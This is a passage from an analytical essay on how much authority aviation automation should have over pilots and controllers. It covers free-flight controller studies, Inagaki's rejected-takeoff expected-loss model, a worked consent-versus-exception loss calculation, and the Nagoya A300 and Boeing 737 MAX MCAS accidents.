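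Other experiments in the series combined different levels of automation in a task where participants first assigned targets to aircraft and then planned the routes. Participants worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A second experiment, with a heavier workload, produced further signs that participants with mixed levels acted on false beliefs about what the automation was set to do.

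This result is relevant to airliners because they also mix levels of automation. A pilot who has just used a function that waits for approval may expect the next one to wait as well. If the next one acts by exception, the pilot may miss the chance to veto it while waiting for an approval request.

### Controllers who intervene only by exception

The free flight proposals of the mid-1990s would have given air traffic controllers a role much like that of a pilot under management by exception. Crews would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would intervene only when crews could not resolve a conflict or the airspace became too busy.

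*Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management* (Smith, McCoy and colleagues, 1996) describes a NASA-funded study of this system, which could not be tested because it did not exist. The researchers gave 40 controllers, pilots, traffic managers and airline dispatchers (who plan and follow flights from the ground) concrete incidents and a set of future rules, and asked them to work out who would do what.

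Dekker and Woods brought together four working controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot for the incident they describe in most detail. They prepared the group with mock pages from future handbooks, then showed them a radar picture in which two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft signalled that its radio had failed. Its altitude reports had stopped too, and its collision avoidance equipment might not be working. Just before the failure, the crew had reported starting a climb.

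The group first tried to establish what the aircraft would do. Its last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that it could be at 37,000 by then. It was flying to its airline's home base and might continue there or land at the nearest suitable airport. The controllers disagreed about which was more likely, and the pilot did not believe that most crews would do what one controller predicted. Someone suggested asking the airline whether its engine data showed a climb. Another objected that this would take a lot of coordination.

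They then considered how to intervene. The firmest proposal was to take all the incoming aircraft under direct control and keep them five miles apart. Others objected that one controller could not suddenly take charge of so many aircraft, and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. A milder option was to let crews keep flying their own routes but have them announce every manoeuvre. But a controller dealing with an emergency would then have to listen to many messages unrelated to it.

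The group next considered controlling only the aircraft at the front, but those behind would still be choosing their own routes, and the controller might accidentally steer the front aircraft toward them. They then considered broadcasting a warning instead, but nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another thought the incoming crews would see the silent aircraft better on their own displays, although its missing altitude would have made those displays less useful.

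So the people whose job was to handle the exception ended up proposing to leave it to everyone else.

### Too early or too late

Dekker and Woods concluded that controllers had to make three linked decisions: when to intervene, how many aircraft to include, and how much freedom to take away from each crew. A controller who intervenes early usually does not know which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them. This adds work, reduces airspace capacity, and is hard to justify to crews who can see nothing wrong.

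A controller who waits before intervening will know which aircraft need instructions but may have time to instruct only a few. Those few will need detailed orders, while the aircraft around them continue to choose their own routes. For example, two airliners flying towards each other, 80 nautical miles apart and closing at 16 nautical miles a minute, will meet in five minutes. If the controller spends three and a half minutes confirming that the crews are not resolving the conflict themselves, 90 seconds remain to contact them and turn the aircraft.

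Controllers had already seen that intervening early could have drawbacks. Smith and colleagues describe an airline that began planning flights from southern Florida to Minneapolis along a route across Chicago O'Hare's departure lanes. The crossing traffic was too complex for the controllers to handle. The short-term solution was to refuse the route in advance or send the flights around the area once they were airborne. This wasted a significant amount of time and fuel, presumably even on days when a flight could have crossed without trouble.

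According to Dekker and Woods, experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. After a close call, they are likely to intervene earlier. But an early intervention stops the conflict from developing, which leaves no evidence of whether the intervention was necessary. Controllers may then drift back towards intervening later, until the next close call.

Alarms do not solve the problem either, because someone has to choose when they sound. A sensitive setting reports problems that a controller might have known were harmless, while a less sensitive one leaves the controller to take over when the situation is already deteriorating. Dekker and Woods prefer automation that continuously shows how much difficulty it is having. Such a display might have helped the crew of the China Airlines 747 off San Francisco.

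The evidence for the dilemma comes from a discussion among six people, and Dekker and Woods chose incidents that would expose the proposed system's weaknesses. The radio failure also ruled out the simplest response, asking the crew what they intended to do. The study therefore cannot show how often controllers would face this dilemma. But the participants could not agree on an intervention even without a time limit, and they would probably have done worse under real time pressure. Other incidents in the series, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same conflict between acting early and acting late.

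Dekker and Woods argue that training could not remove the dilemma. This seems right, because gathering evidence will always take time. Training and clear procedures could still reduce that time, which may be enough in some incidents.

### How far this applies to two pilots in one aircraft

A crew supervises only one aircraft, so the pilots mostly don't have to decide how many aircraft to include. They still have to decide when to intervene and how much control to take from the automation. They may be able to change a target, select a simpler autopilot mode or disconnect the autopilot.

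Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute and should level off at 10,000 feet. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot at 9,000 feet because it might not level off, the intervention will almost always be unnecessary, and one pilot will then have to fly by hand. Waiting until 9,800 feet gives the pilot better evidence but leaves only eight seconds before the aircraft reaches 10,000. The pilot faces the same dilemma as the controllers and has less than a minute to resolve it, but can control the aircraft directly, which they could not.

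The figures for veto windows are harder to transfer to the flight deck. In the 2004 experiments, an operator with four aircraft had to judge a new image or route about every twelve seconds. An airline pilot in cruise may receive no proposals for an hour. The pilot has more time for each proposal but less reason to be looking at the right display when it appears. A window based on the average response time of an attentive person could easily be too short.

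Ruff and colleagues also thought people might leave more to the automation in sessions longer than sixteen minutes. As in the MIT experiments, errors were frequent enough to keep people checking, at least in the less reliable condition, so the results could underestimate the risk of management by exception on the flight deck.

Pilots have the advantage of feeling the aircraft move. But they feel a turn or descent only after it has begun, so motion helps them interrupt a wrong action more than veto one. It also does not help when a wrong action feels the same as a correct one, as when an aircraft descends through a deleted altitude restriction.

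Being aboard may also affect how readily people intervene. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes tests of an aircraft that could fly itself with a crew on board. According to the researchers, a crew member takes over when the situation requires more trust than he or she has in the system. While the aircraft was taxiing, risk and workload were low, and trust was fairly stable. During the takeoff roll, the level of trust required rose steadily as the crew perceived more risk and had more to do.

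The engineers might also see the system working as designed while the test pilot found its performance unsatisfactory and grew impatient. A pilot could therefore take over even though nothing had gone wrong. The researchers inferred trust after the flights, from tests designed for other purposes, and did not compare consent with exception. Still, their observations suggest that people aboard may be quicker to stop wrong actions and also more likely to interfere with correct ones, a possibility that the desk experiments mostly ignored.

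The second pilot should help somewhat, because one pilot can answer the automation while the other talks to a controller, so fewer veto windows should run out. The two may still be no better than one at catching the automation's mistakes, as Skitka found with pairs of students.

Management by exception also makes it harder for pilots to know whether their colleague has checked something. Under management by consent, someone has to approve the action, and the other pilot can see or hear the approval. Under management by exception, a pilot who has checked a descent and found it acceptable does nothing, and so does a pilot who has not noticed the message. Unless the crew's procedures require one of them to speak, each may assume that the other has checked it.

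## The rejected takeoff: calculating who should act by default

When an engine fails late in the takeoff run, the crew must decide at once whether to continue or stop. They have no time to consider a proposal, and a veto window would run out before many pilots had understood the message. But there are only two options and the deadline is exact, so researchers can calculate whether a person or a computer should choose.

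The deadline is a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The FAA's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* defines V1 as the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still stay on the runway. It also defines V1 as the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The margins are thinnest when the aircraft is as heavy as the runway allows. The standard rule is to stop if an engine fails before V1 and to continue if it fails after V1.

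The pilot has to decide before V1, because the first stopping action must have begun by that speed. Certification allows at least one second between the failure and that action. Near V1, a heavy airliner travels 200 to 300 feet and gains three to six knots every second. According to Inagaki, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and start to pull back the throttles.

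The engines are already at takeoff thrust, so the takeoff continues if the pilot does nothing. If an engine fails, this default is wrong just before V1 and right just after it.

### Stopping too late

Pilots rarely have to decide whether to reject a takeoff. The FAA estimates that crews reject one takeoff in 3,000, and that more than three-quarters of these rejections happen at 80 knots or less, where stopping is easy. A long-haul pilot might reject one takeoff in thirty years. But by the end of 2003, the FAA had counted 97 accidents and serious incidents in which a jet ran off the runway after a rejected takeoff, killing more than 400 people in total. The crew began to stop after V1 in 55 percent of these cases, and in about 52 percent the aircraft could apparently have taken off and landed safely. One crew stopped because a cockpit side window opened at four knots above V1, and the aircraft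 hit a fence and caught fire.

A Dutch study, *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010), found that training had only a limited effect. It examined 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the crew began to stop after V1. With hindsight, Van Es judged 51 percent of the decisions wrong in the years up to 1993, when the industry issued new training material, and 44 percent wrong afterwards. Both studies leave out nearly all the crews who continued without trouble, so they do not show how often pilots choose wrongly.

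Slow reactions are part of the problem. Van Es cites a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. In 14 percent of cases, the crew took at least two seconds to call out the failure, and in 35 percent, the pilot took at least two more seconds to react to the call. In a later simulator study, Harris and Khan found that pilots responded faster as speed rose but more slowly again close to V1, apparently hesitating when delay was most dangerous.

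### Inagaki's analysis

Inagaki used a probability model, published in 2000, to examine who should decide whether to reject a takeoff after an engine failure alert. In the model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may judge it correctly, judge it wrongly, or hesitate. A pilot who hesitates then follows either a trustful policy, assuming that the engine has failed, or a distrustful policy, assuming that it is working.

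The model includes three kinds of loss. The crew may take off when they should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. They may stop unnecessarily, or stop too late and run off the runway. Inagaki compared the expected loss, which is the average loss weighted by probability, for an automated system, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot.

*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) gives results for four possible alert times.

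| When the alert comes | Who can begin to stop by V1 | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far below V1 | Pilot or automation | Lowest for the distrustful pilot, highest for the automation |
| Shortly before V1 | Automation, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Lower for the distrustful pilot than the trustful one; the automation may be better or worse than either |
| Almost at V1 | Automation only | As in the row above |
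| Almost at V1, but later still | Neither | Lowest for the automation, highest for the trustful pilot |

Some of these losses can also be equal. Inagaki concluded that neither the pilot nor the automation should always decide. The pilot should have authority at low speed, and the computer should have it when it is too late to stop. In between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

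The low-speed result makes sense if the automation treats every alert as real. A pilot may recognise a false alert and avoid a needless stop, and a short delay does little harm while plenty of runway remains.

In the last row, the right choice is to continue whether or not the engine has failed. A distrustful pilot who hesitates will continue, but only because they doubt that the engine has failed. A trustful pilot who hesitates treats the failure as real and may try to stop, which leads to an overrun. The automation does better simply because it takes into account that it is too late to stop.

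The three losses do not include failing to get airborne. A crew that loses an engine far below V1 and continues may run out of runway before reaching flying speed, which would be much worse than an emergency landing. This omission may explain why distrust looks harmless even at low speed. The omission matters less near V1, where an aircraft with one failed engine can still fly.

### Clearer messages and the simulator experiment

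Inagaki's analysis also suggested that the decision could be left with the pilot if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of the conventional "Engine failure". The pilot should stop if an "Engine failure" alert appears before V1 and continue if it appears after, and has to work out which applies. In the model, when it is too late to stop, a "Go" message makes the pilot's expected loss equal to the automation's because the pilot no longer has to interpret the alert.

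Inagaki, Yasuhiko Takae and Neville Moray tested this in a simulator of a two-engine aircraft. They varied the display, when the alert came, and who had control. The pilot had full authority in the manual mode, while in the other mode the computer could take over and continue the takeoff when it determined that the pilot could no longer begin to stop before V1.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* that the clearer messages "Go" and "Abort" were more effective than an "Engine Failure" caution. But Inagaki reports that even with these messages, some overruns occurred in the manual mode, while none occurred when the computer could take over.

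The overruns in the manual mode are the more informative result. In the model, pilots given the right message did as well as the automation, but in the simulator they did not. The lack of overruns in the other mode is less surprising, because a computer that keeps the aircraft going prevents the late stops that cause overruns. The experiment is good evidence that the computer can carry out the rule, but it does not show that the rule is right for every emergency.

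An "Abort" message also goes out of date quickly. It may be correct when it appears but wrong a second later, when the pilot's hand reaches the throttles. Inagaki and colleagues argued that such short-lived advice could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. They proposed a display showing how long the advice remained valid.

Inagaki, Moray and Makoto Itoh had already added a level to Sheridan's scale for emergencies of this kind. At level 6.5, the computer acts immediately after announcing what it will do. The pilot has no chance to veto the action, unlike at level 6, but the announcement should make it less surprising.

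### Comparing the expected losses

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a general criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. It combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how bad each outcome is. A similar calculation can compare management by consent with management by exception. The example below uses invented numbers.

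| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Probability that the automation's proposed action is wrong | 0.02 |
| W | Cost of carrying out a wrong action | 100 |
| D | Cost of not carrying out a right action in time | 10 |
| a_w | Probability that pilots approve a wrong action | 0.40 |
| a_r | Probability that pilots approve a right action in time | 0.95 |
| s_w | Probability that pilots stop a wrong action | 0.50 |
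| s_r | Probability that pilots stop a right action | 0.01 |

Under management by consent, a loss occurs when pilots approve a wrong action or fail to approve a right one in time:

Expected loss under consent = p·a_w·W + (1 − p)(1 − a_r)·D

Under management by exception, a loss occurs when pilots fail to stop a wrong action or stop a right one:

Expected loss under exception = p(1 − s_w)·W + (1 − p)·s_r·D

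In 1,000 proposals, 20 would be wrong and 980 right. Under management by consent, the pilots approve 8 of the wrong ones, for a penalty of 800, and fail to approve 49 of the right ones in time, for a penalty of 490. The total is 1,290, or 1.29 per proposal. Under management by exception, 10 wrong actions go ahead, for a penalty of 1,000, and the pilots stop about 10 right ones, for a penalty of 98. The total is 1,098, or 1.098 per proposal.

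Management by exception therefore does better in this example, although it lets more wrong actions through. Under management by consent, the pilots leave too many right actions undone.

A small increase in the share of right actions that pilots approve in time would reverse the result. If they approve 99 percent instead of 95 percent, the loss under consent falls to 0.898, below the loss under exception. The two modes break even at about 97 percent. In this example, reaching 99 percent by making right proposals easier to recognise and approve would reduce the loss by 0.392 per proposal, about twice as much as switching from consent to exception.

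The result also depends on the other values. With the original numbers, consent has the lower loss if the automation is wrong more than about 3.8 percent of the time. Consent is also slightly better if pilots stop only 40 percent of wrong actions under exception, which raises the loss under exception to 1.298. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely enough to rely on such small differences. Even within the MIT experiment, detection rates varied widely with the type of error.

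The general condition is easier to use than any one set of numbers. Exception has the lower expected loss when

(1 − p)(1 − a_r − s_r)·D > p(1 − s_w − a_w)·W

The left side is the benefit of getting more correct actions done in time, and the right side is the harm from letting more wrong ones through. If pilots would stop exactly the wrong actions that they would have refused to approve, the right side is zero. Management by exception is then better whenever pilots would fail to approve a correct action more often than they would stop one.

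Pilots do sometimes stop a correct action. In *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*, Masson quotes an account of a takeoff from London Gatwick in June 2024. When the automatic voice called "V1", the first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. He briefly pushed them forward again, then rejected the takeoff. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left and a brake fire. The first officer, who was experienced on the type, could not explain his action.

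### When the pilot cannot respond

If the pilots have no time to respond, they neither approve nor stop anything, so a_w, a_r, s_w and s_r are all zero. Management by consent then loses (1 − p)D because no right action happens, and management by exception loses pW because every wrong action happens. Exception is better only if pW is less than (1 − p)D.

With the example's numbers, management by exception would lose 2 and management by consent 9.8. If the automation were wrong 10 percent of the time, exception would lose 10 and consent 9. A shortage of time therefore doesn't justify automatic action unless the automation is also reliable enough, given the harm its errors would do.

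The same test applies to a computer that would prevent pilots from stopping after V1. Suppose a pilot has begun to stop and the computer must either allow it or keep the aircraft going, with no time for the pilot to override it. Keeping the aircraft going avoids an overrun with harm D if the aircraft can fly, but causes harm W if it cannot. If W is ten times D, the computer should intervene only if fewer than one in eleven aircraft in this situation are unable to fly.

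The accident record does not clearly support a general ban on late stops. The FAA found virtually no case in which an airline crew chose to continue a takeoff and the aircraft could not fly. But that may be partly because crews stopped when they sensed that the aircraft would not fly. *Exception to the Rule* (Lacagnina, 2019) describes a crew that was right to reject a takeoff several seconds after V1, when the aircraft's nose would not lift.

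Van Es judged 32 percent of the decisions in his later period correct and another 24 percent unclear. A computer that blocked every late stop would have prevented the wrong ones but also overruled the crews who were right. Some of those crews had decided before V1 and acted late, and the sample contains only accidents and serious incidents, so the true share of justified late stops could be quite different. But it would have to be much lower than 32 percent to meet the one-in-eleven limit.

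Engine failures are a stronger case for automation, because an aircraft with one failed engine can normally continue the takeoff from V1. Inagaki's result applies to engine-failure alerts. But after 1993, 82 percent of the late stops that van Es studied had other causes, such as burst tyres or wrongly set controls. A computer would also have to know that the failed engine was the only problem. In 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 at Frankfurt saw two buzzards over the runway just before a loud bang. One engine had ingested a bird, but he believed that two engines were damaged, and he stopped after V1. An engine sensor might have indicated the damage more accurately, but pilots can also see hazards that no sensor detects.

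People may also object to being blocked. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) compared warnings with automatic action in cars. Their calculation assumed that errors in judging the traffic were independent of errors in judging the driver's behaviour. Automatic action prevented more accidents, because some drivers do not respond to warnings, but a mistaken intervention did more harm than a mistaken warning. In simulator experiments, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented accidents. A computer that continues a takeoff against the pilot's wishes is more like the system that blocked lane changes.

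### What the expected-loss model leaves out

The model treats a wrong action that the pilot stops as harmless, but the action may do harm before the pilot stops it. If an automatic system wrongly closed the throttles at high speed, a pilot who pushed them forward again would already have lost speed and runway. In the worked example, pilots managing by exception stop one wrong action for every hundred proposals. If each stopped action still cost about 19, roughly a fifth of the cost of a wrong action that runs its course, management by exception would lose its advantage.

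The model also holds the pilots' skill and attention fixed, but both may change with the mode. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Pilots who never had to reject a takeoff themselves would depend entirely on simulator training to do it when the automation failed. A designer who measures s_w in the first month of a new system may therefore overestimate its value in later years. Management by consent can deteriorate too, if pilots get used to approving whatever the automation proposes.

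Errors also tend to cluster in difficult conditions, when pilots are least able to catch them. Suppose again that 20 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, but 11 of them fall in the hardest tenth of situations. Suppose also that pilots would stop 14 percent of wrong actions there and 54 percent elsewhere, which averages 50 percent across all situations. They would then miss nearly 14 of the 20 wrong actions, instead of the 10 we would expect from the average. Clustering would also raise the losses under consent, so it does not automatically favour either mode. To compare the modes fairly, researchers would have to measure how pilots perform in the situations where the automation is most likely to be wrong.

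## Automation the crew had to undo: Nagoya and the Boeing 737 MAX

The expected-loss model treats a wrong action as harmless once the pilot stops it. That assumption failed in the crashes of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 and a Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia in 2019. In both cases, automation moved the horizontal stabiliser, which stayed in its new position after the crew switched that automation off.

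The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Hinged panels along its rear edge, called elevators, move when a pilot pushes or pulls the control column. Holding the column off centre is tiring, so the pilot or autopilot trims the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser until the force on the column disappears. On the A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so one degree of stabiliser has much more effect than one degree of elevator. If the stabiliser tilts far enough the wrong way, a pilot may not be able to hold the nose where it should be with the column alone.

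### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggers the go lever, which selects go-around mode |
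| 5 | The captain points out the mistake, and soon afterwards says to disengage it |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which adopt go-around mode |
| About 32 | The stabiliser reaches its nose-up limit |
| 44 | The first officer disengages the autopilots |
| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling sets full thrust, which pitches the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes the controls |
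| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and increases thrust to climb away |
| 86 | The aircraft, already stalled, begins to fall from about 1,730 feet |
| 100 | It hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board |

Pilots use go-around mode to abandon a landing and climb. The lever that selects it sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as the fingers of a hand gripping that knob, so it is easy to trigger by accident. The commission could not determine which pilot engaged the autopilots. It thought the crew probably wanted help getting back down to the normal descent path, but because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots commanded a climb.

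The first officer was already pushing the column forward and kept pushing as the captain instructed. The autopilots tilted the stabiliser nose-up while the first officer held the elevators nose-down, and for a while their effects roughly cancelled out. The first officer also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began to descend, so the pushing appeared to work. Meanwhile, the stabiliser moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up.

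The captain had noticed at once that the aircraft was in go-around mode and mentioned it twice more, but the crew did not know how to leave the mode. Pressing the button for landing mode had no effect unless the pilots first selected other modes for both the vertical and the horizontal path. They also seem not to have noticed that the stabiliser was moving.

The cockpit recorder picked up three clicks, probably from the trim switch, while the autopilots were on and the switch had no effect. The switch worked again once the first officer disengaged the autopilots, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit for another 22 seconds. During that time, the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The captain then trimmed nose-down only intermittently as the aircraft began its steep climb.

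### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

Pushing the column hard enough overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but left it in control of the stabiliser. The autopilot was commanding a climb, and when the aircraft did not climb, the autopilot trimmed it further nose-up. The aircraft went further out of trim the longer the first officer pushed.

Airbus had provided this override to protect against a faulty autopilot. The operating manual explained that purpose but also warned pilots not to override an autopilot that was working normally, and it didn't explain how to tell whether the autopilot was faulty. The captain had flown Boeing 747s, and the commission thought this experience might have led him to believe that overriding the autopilot was safe.

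After an incident in 1985, Airbus had changed the design so that a force of 15 kilograms on the column would disconnect the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. Aircraft then got badly out of trim in go-around mode at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991. In June 1993 Airbus offered a further modification that covered go-around mode above 400 feet, but classed it as recommended, not mandatory. China Airlines decided to install it when a flight control computer next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the accident.

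Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting out of trim. This is convincing because the first officer was already pushing when the autopilots came on at about 1,040 feet, and the modification would have made that natural reaction work as a veto.

The A300 was originally designed to alert pilots with a sound whenever the stabiliser moved. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The crew still had a position indicator and a turning trim wheel on each side of the centre pedestal, but it was night and the cockpit was dark.

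The crew's training had not made up for this. The first officer's simulator record had a tick beside an exercise on misusing the autopilot in go-around mode, but the commission could not establish what the exercise involved. The captain had trained from an older checklist that did not include the exercise.

### What MCAS did and how pilots could stop it

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. The aim was to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019).

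In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the original version of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, the software tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds. It did this without the crew's consent and without notifying them, so MCAS was management by exception with no chance to veto the action before it began.

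One faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS. If the sensor kept reporting a high angle of attack, MCAS would act again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming against it.

The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control column, but only until MCAS next activated. Two cutout switches between the pilots stopped MCAS for good by disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disabled the trim switches, so the pilots then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Extending the flaps also kept MCAS from acting, but a crew would extend them for that purpose only if it knew about MCAS.

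A summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' report on the first crash, calls MCAS "undisclosed". Pilots therefore had no description of the system, but they did have a checklist for a runaway stabiliser, the symptom MCAS might cause. Its steps were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches and trim by hand.

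### Three crews with the same fault

The first crew to face the fault, on the Lion Air flight before the accident, landed safely. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight. The speed and altitude readings on the left also differed from those on the right.

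After the flaps came up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew trimmed against several activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB's list of what the captain reported does not include the trim movements, and KNKT found that the crew's written defect entry was incomplete. The airline did not fix the fault.

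On 29 October 2018 a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. They had the same warnings and asked the controller to confirm their altitude and speed. After MCAS had activated twice, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and the NTSB mentions no activations then. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began activating again, more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation with the trim switches, but the last few only partly, and the NTSB's account records no use of the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

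This crew had a control that worked and used it repeatedly, but they had to counter every activation. If a crew has a 95 percent chance of fully countering each activation, the chance of fully countering 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A single lapse need not cause a crash, because the pilot can trim further the next time, but the error can build up with each repetition.

### Ethiopian 302: switching off the motor too early

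Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning to the flight manual that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. If this happened, pilots were to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines' records showed that it had revised its manual.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the sensor read as much as 59 degrees higher than the one on the right, and the stick shaker started. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected automatically about half a minute later. MCAS then activated for the first time.

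In nine seconds, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain was soon pulling with about 90 pounds of force. Fourteen seconds after the activation began, the captain trimmed nose-up for only two seconds, which brought the stabiliser to 2.3 units. Then MCAS activated again. This time the captain trimmed for nine seconds, which cancelled the second activation but not the remaining effect of the first.

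The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They probably cut off the motor 38 seconds after the first activation began. When MCAS issued a third command five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move.

The intervention had stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but the stabiliser was still at 2.3 units, and the motor that could most easily have moved it back was off. The rates on the flight recorder suggest that the captain would have needed to hold the trim switch for about 11 more seconds to return the stabiliser to 4.6 units.

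The aircraft was also accelerating, with the engines still close to takeoff power, and its speed passed the 340-knot limit about 40 seconds after the cutout. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. The likely reason is that air loads on a badly trimmed stabiliser increase with speed and can make the trim wheel very hard to turn. The first officer also had little time for the wheel, because the captain needed help pulling on the column. The nose rose when both pulled but dropped when only one did.

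They held the aircraft this way for about two and a half minutes, with an average force of 94 pounds, and climbed to 6,200 feet above the airfield. During this time they reviewed the warnings and identified the left angle-of-attack sensor as one source of trouble. Then they turned the motor back on. The captain made two nose-up inputs, both too short to have much effect. Five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

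The table separates three things that the crews needed in order to recover.

| Flight | Noticing the movement | Diagnosing it | Having a usable control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nagoya | Noticed the mode but apparently not the stabiliser | Did not know how to leave the mode or that pushing made the trim worse | Trim switch disabled until the autopilots were off, then barely used |
| Lion Air, previous flight | Yes, after several activations | Well enough to choose the right switches | Yes, including the hand wheel |
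| Lion Air 610 | Responded to every activation | Apparently not recognised as a case for the cutout switches | Trim switches worked, but only for seconds at a time |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | Well enough to choose the cutout switches after 38 seconds | Cutout worked, but the hand wheel did not |

The crews of both MAX accident flights had formal authority over the stabiliser throughout, but on Ethiopian 302 its practical effect depended on the order in which the crew used the controls. They switched off the trim motor before trimming fully and had to hold the nose up by force. Trimming fully first would have left the aircraft manageable.

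### The assumption of immediate action

Boeing's safety analysis had considered MCAS moving the stabiliser when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major", a level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", meaning that it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. A more serious classification would have set stricter design requirements.

The classification depended on what pilots would do. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column. It also assumed that they could fly level using the column alone or the trim, and that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy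 control forces, but the passage the NTSB quotes doesn't give a number of seconds.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to the hazard by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause the movement, so the stick shaker did not activate and the speed and altitude readings did not disagree. The airline crews faced these problems along with the stabiliser movement and had to work out which mattered most.

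The behaviour of MCAS also made it harder for pilots to recognise that the runaway stabiliser checklist applied. The word "runaway" suggests continuous movement, but MCAS stopped after several seconds and paused whenever the pilot trimmed. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because the existing system that MCAS extended trims the 737 automatically during manual flight.

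The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that a failure might cause, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. It also asked the FAA to ensure the same was done for other US-certified airliners, and to notify foreign regulators. Two more recommendations asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to build them into its rules. The last two asked it to set standards for displays that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and to require their installation.

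The need for better methods had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Changes to US law and FAA guidance followed the MAX accidents, 17 years later.

### How much weight to give the crews

In its 2019 report, the NTSB criticised the safety analysis. It stated that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so the report makes no finding on whether they were at fault.

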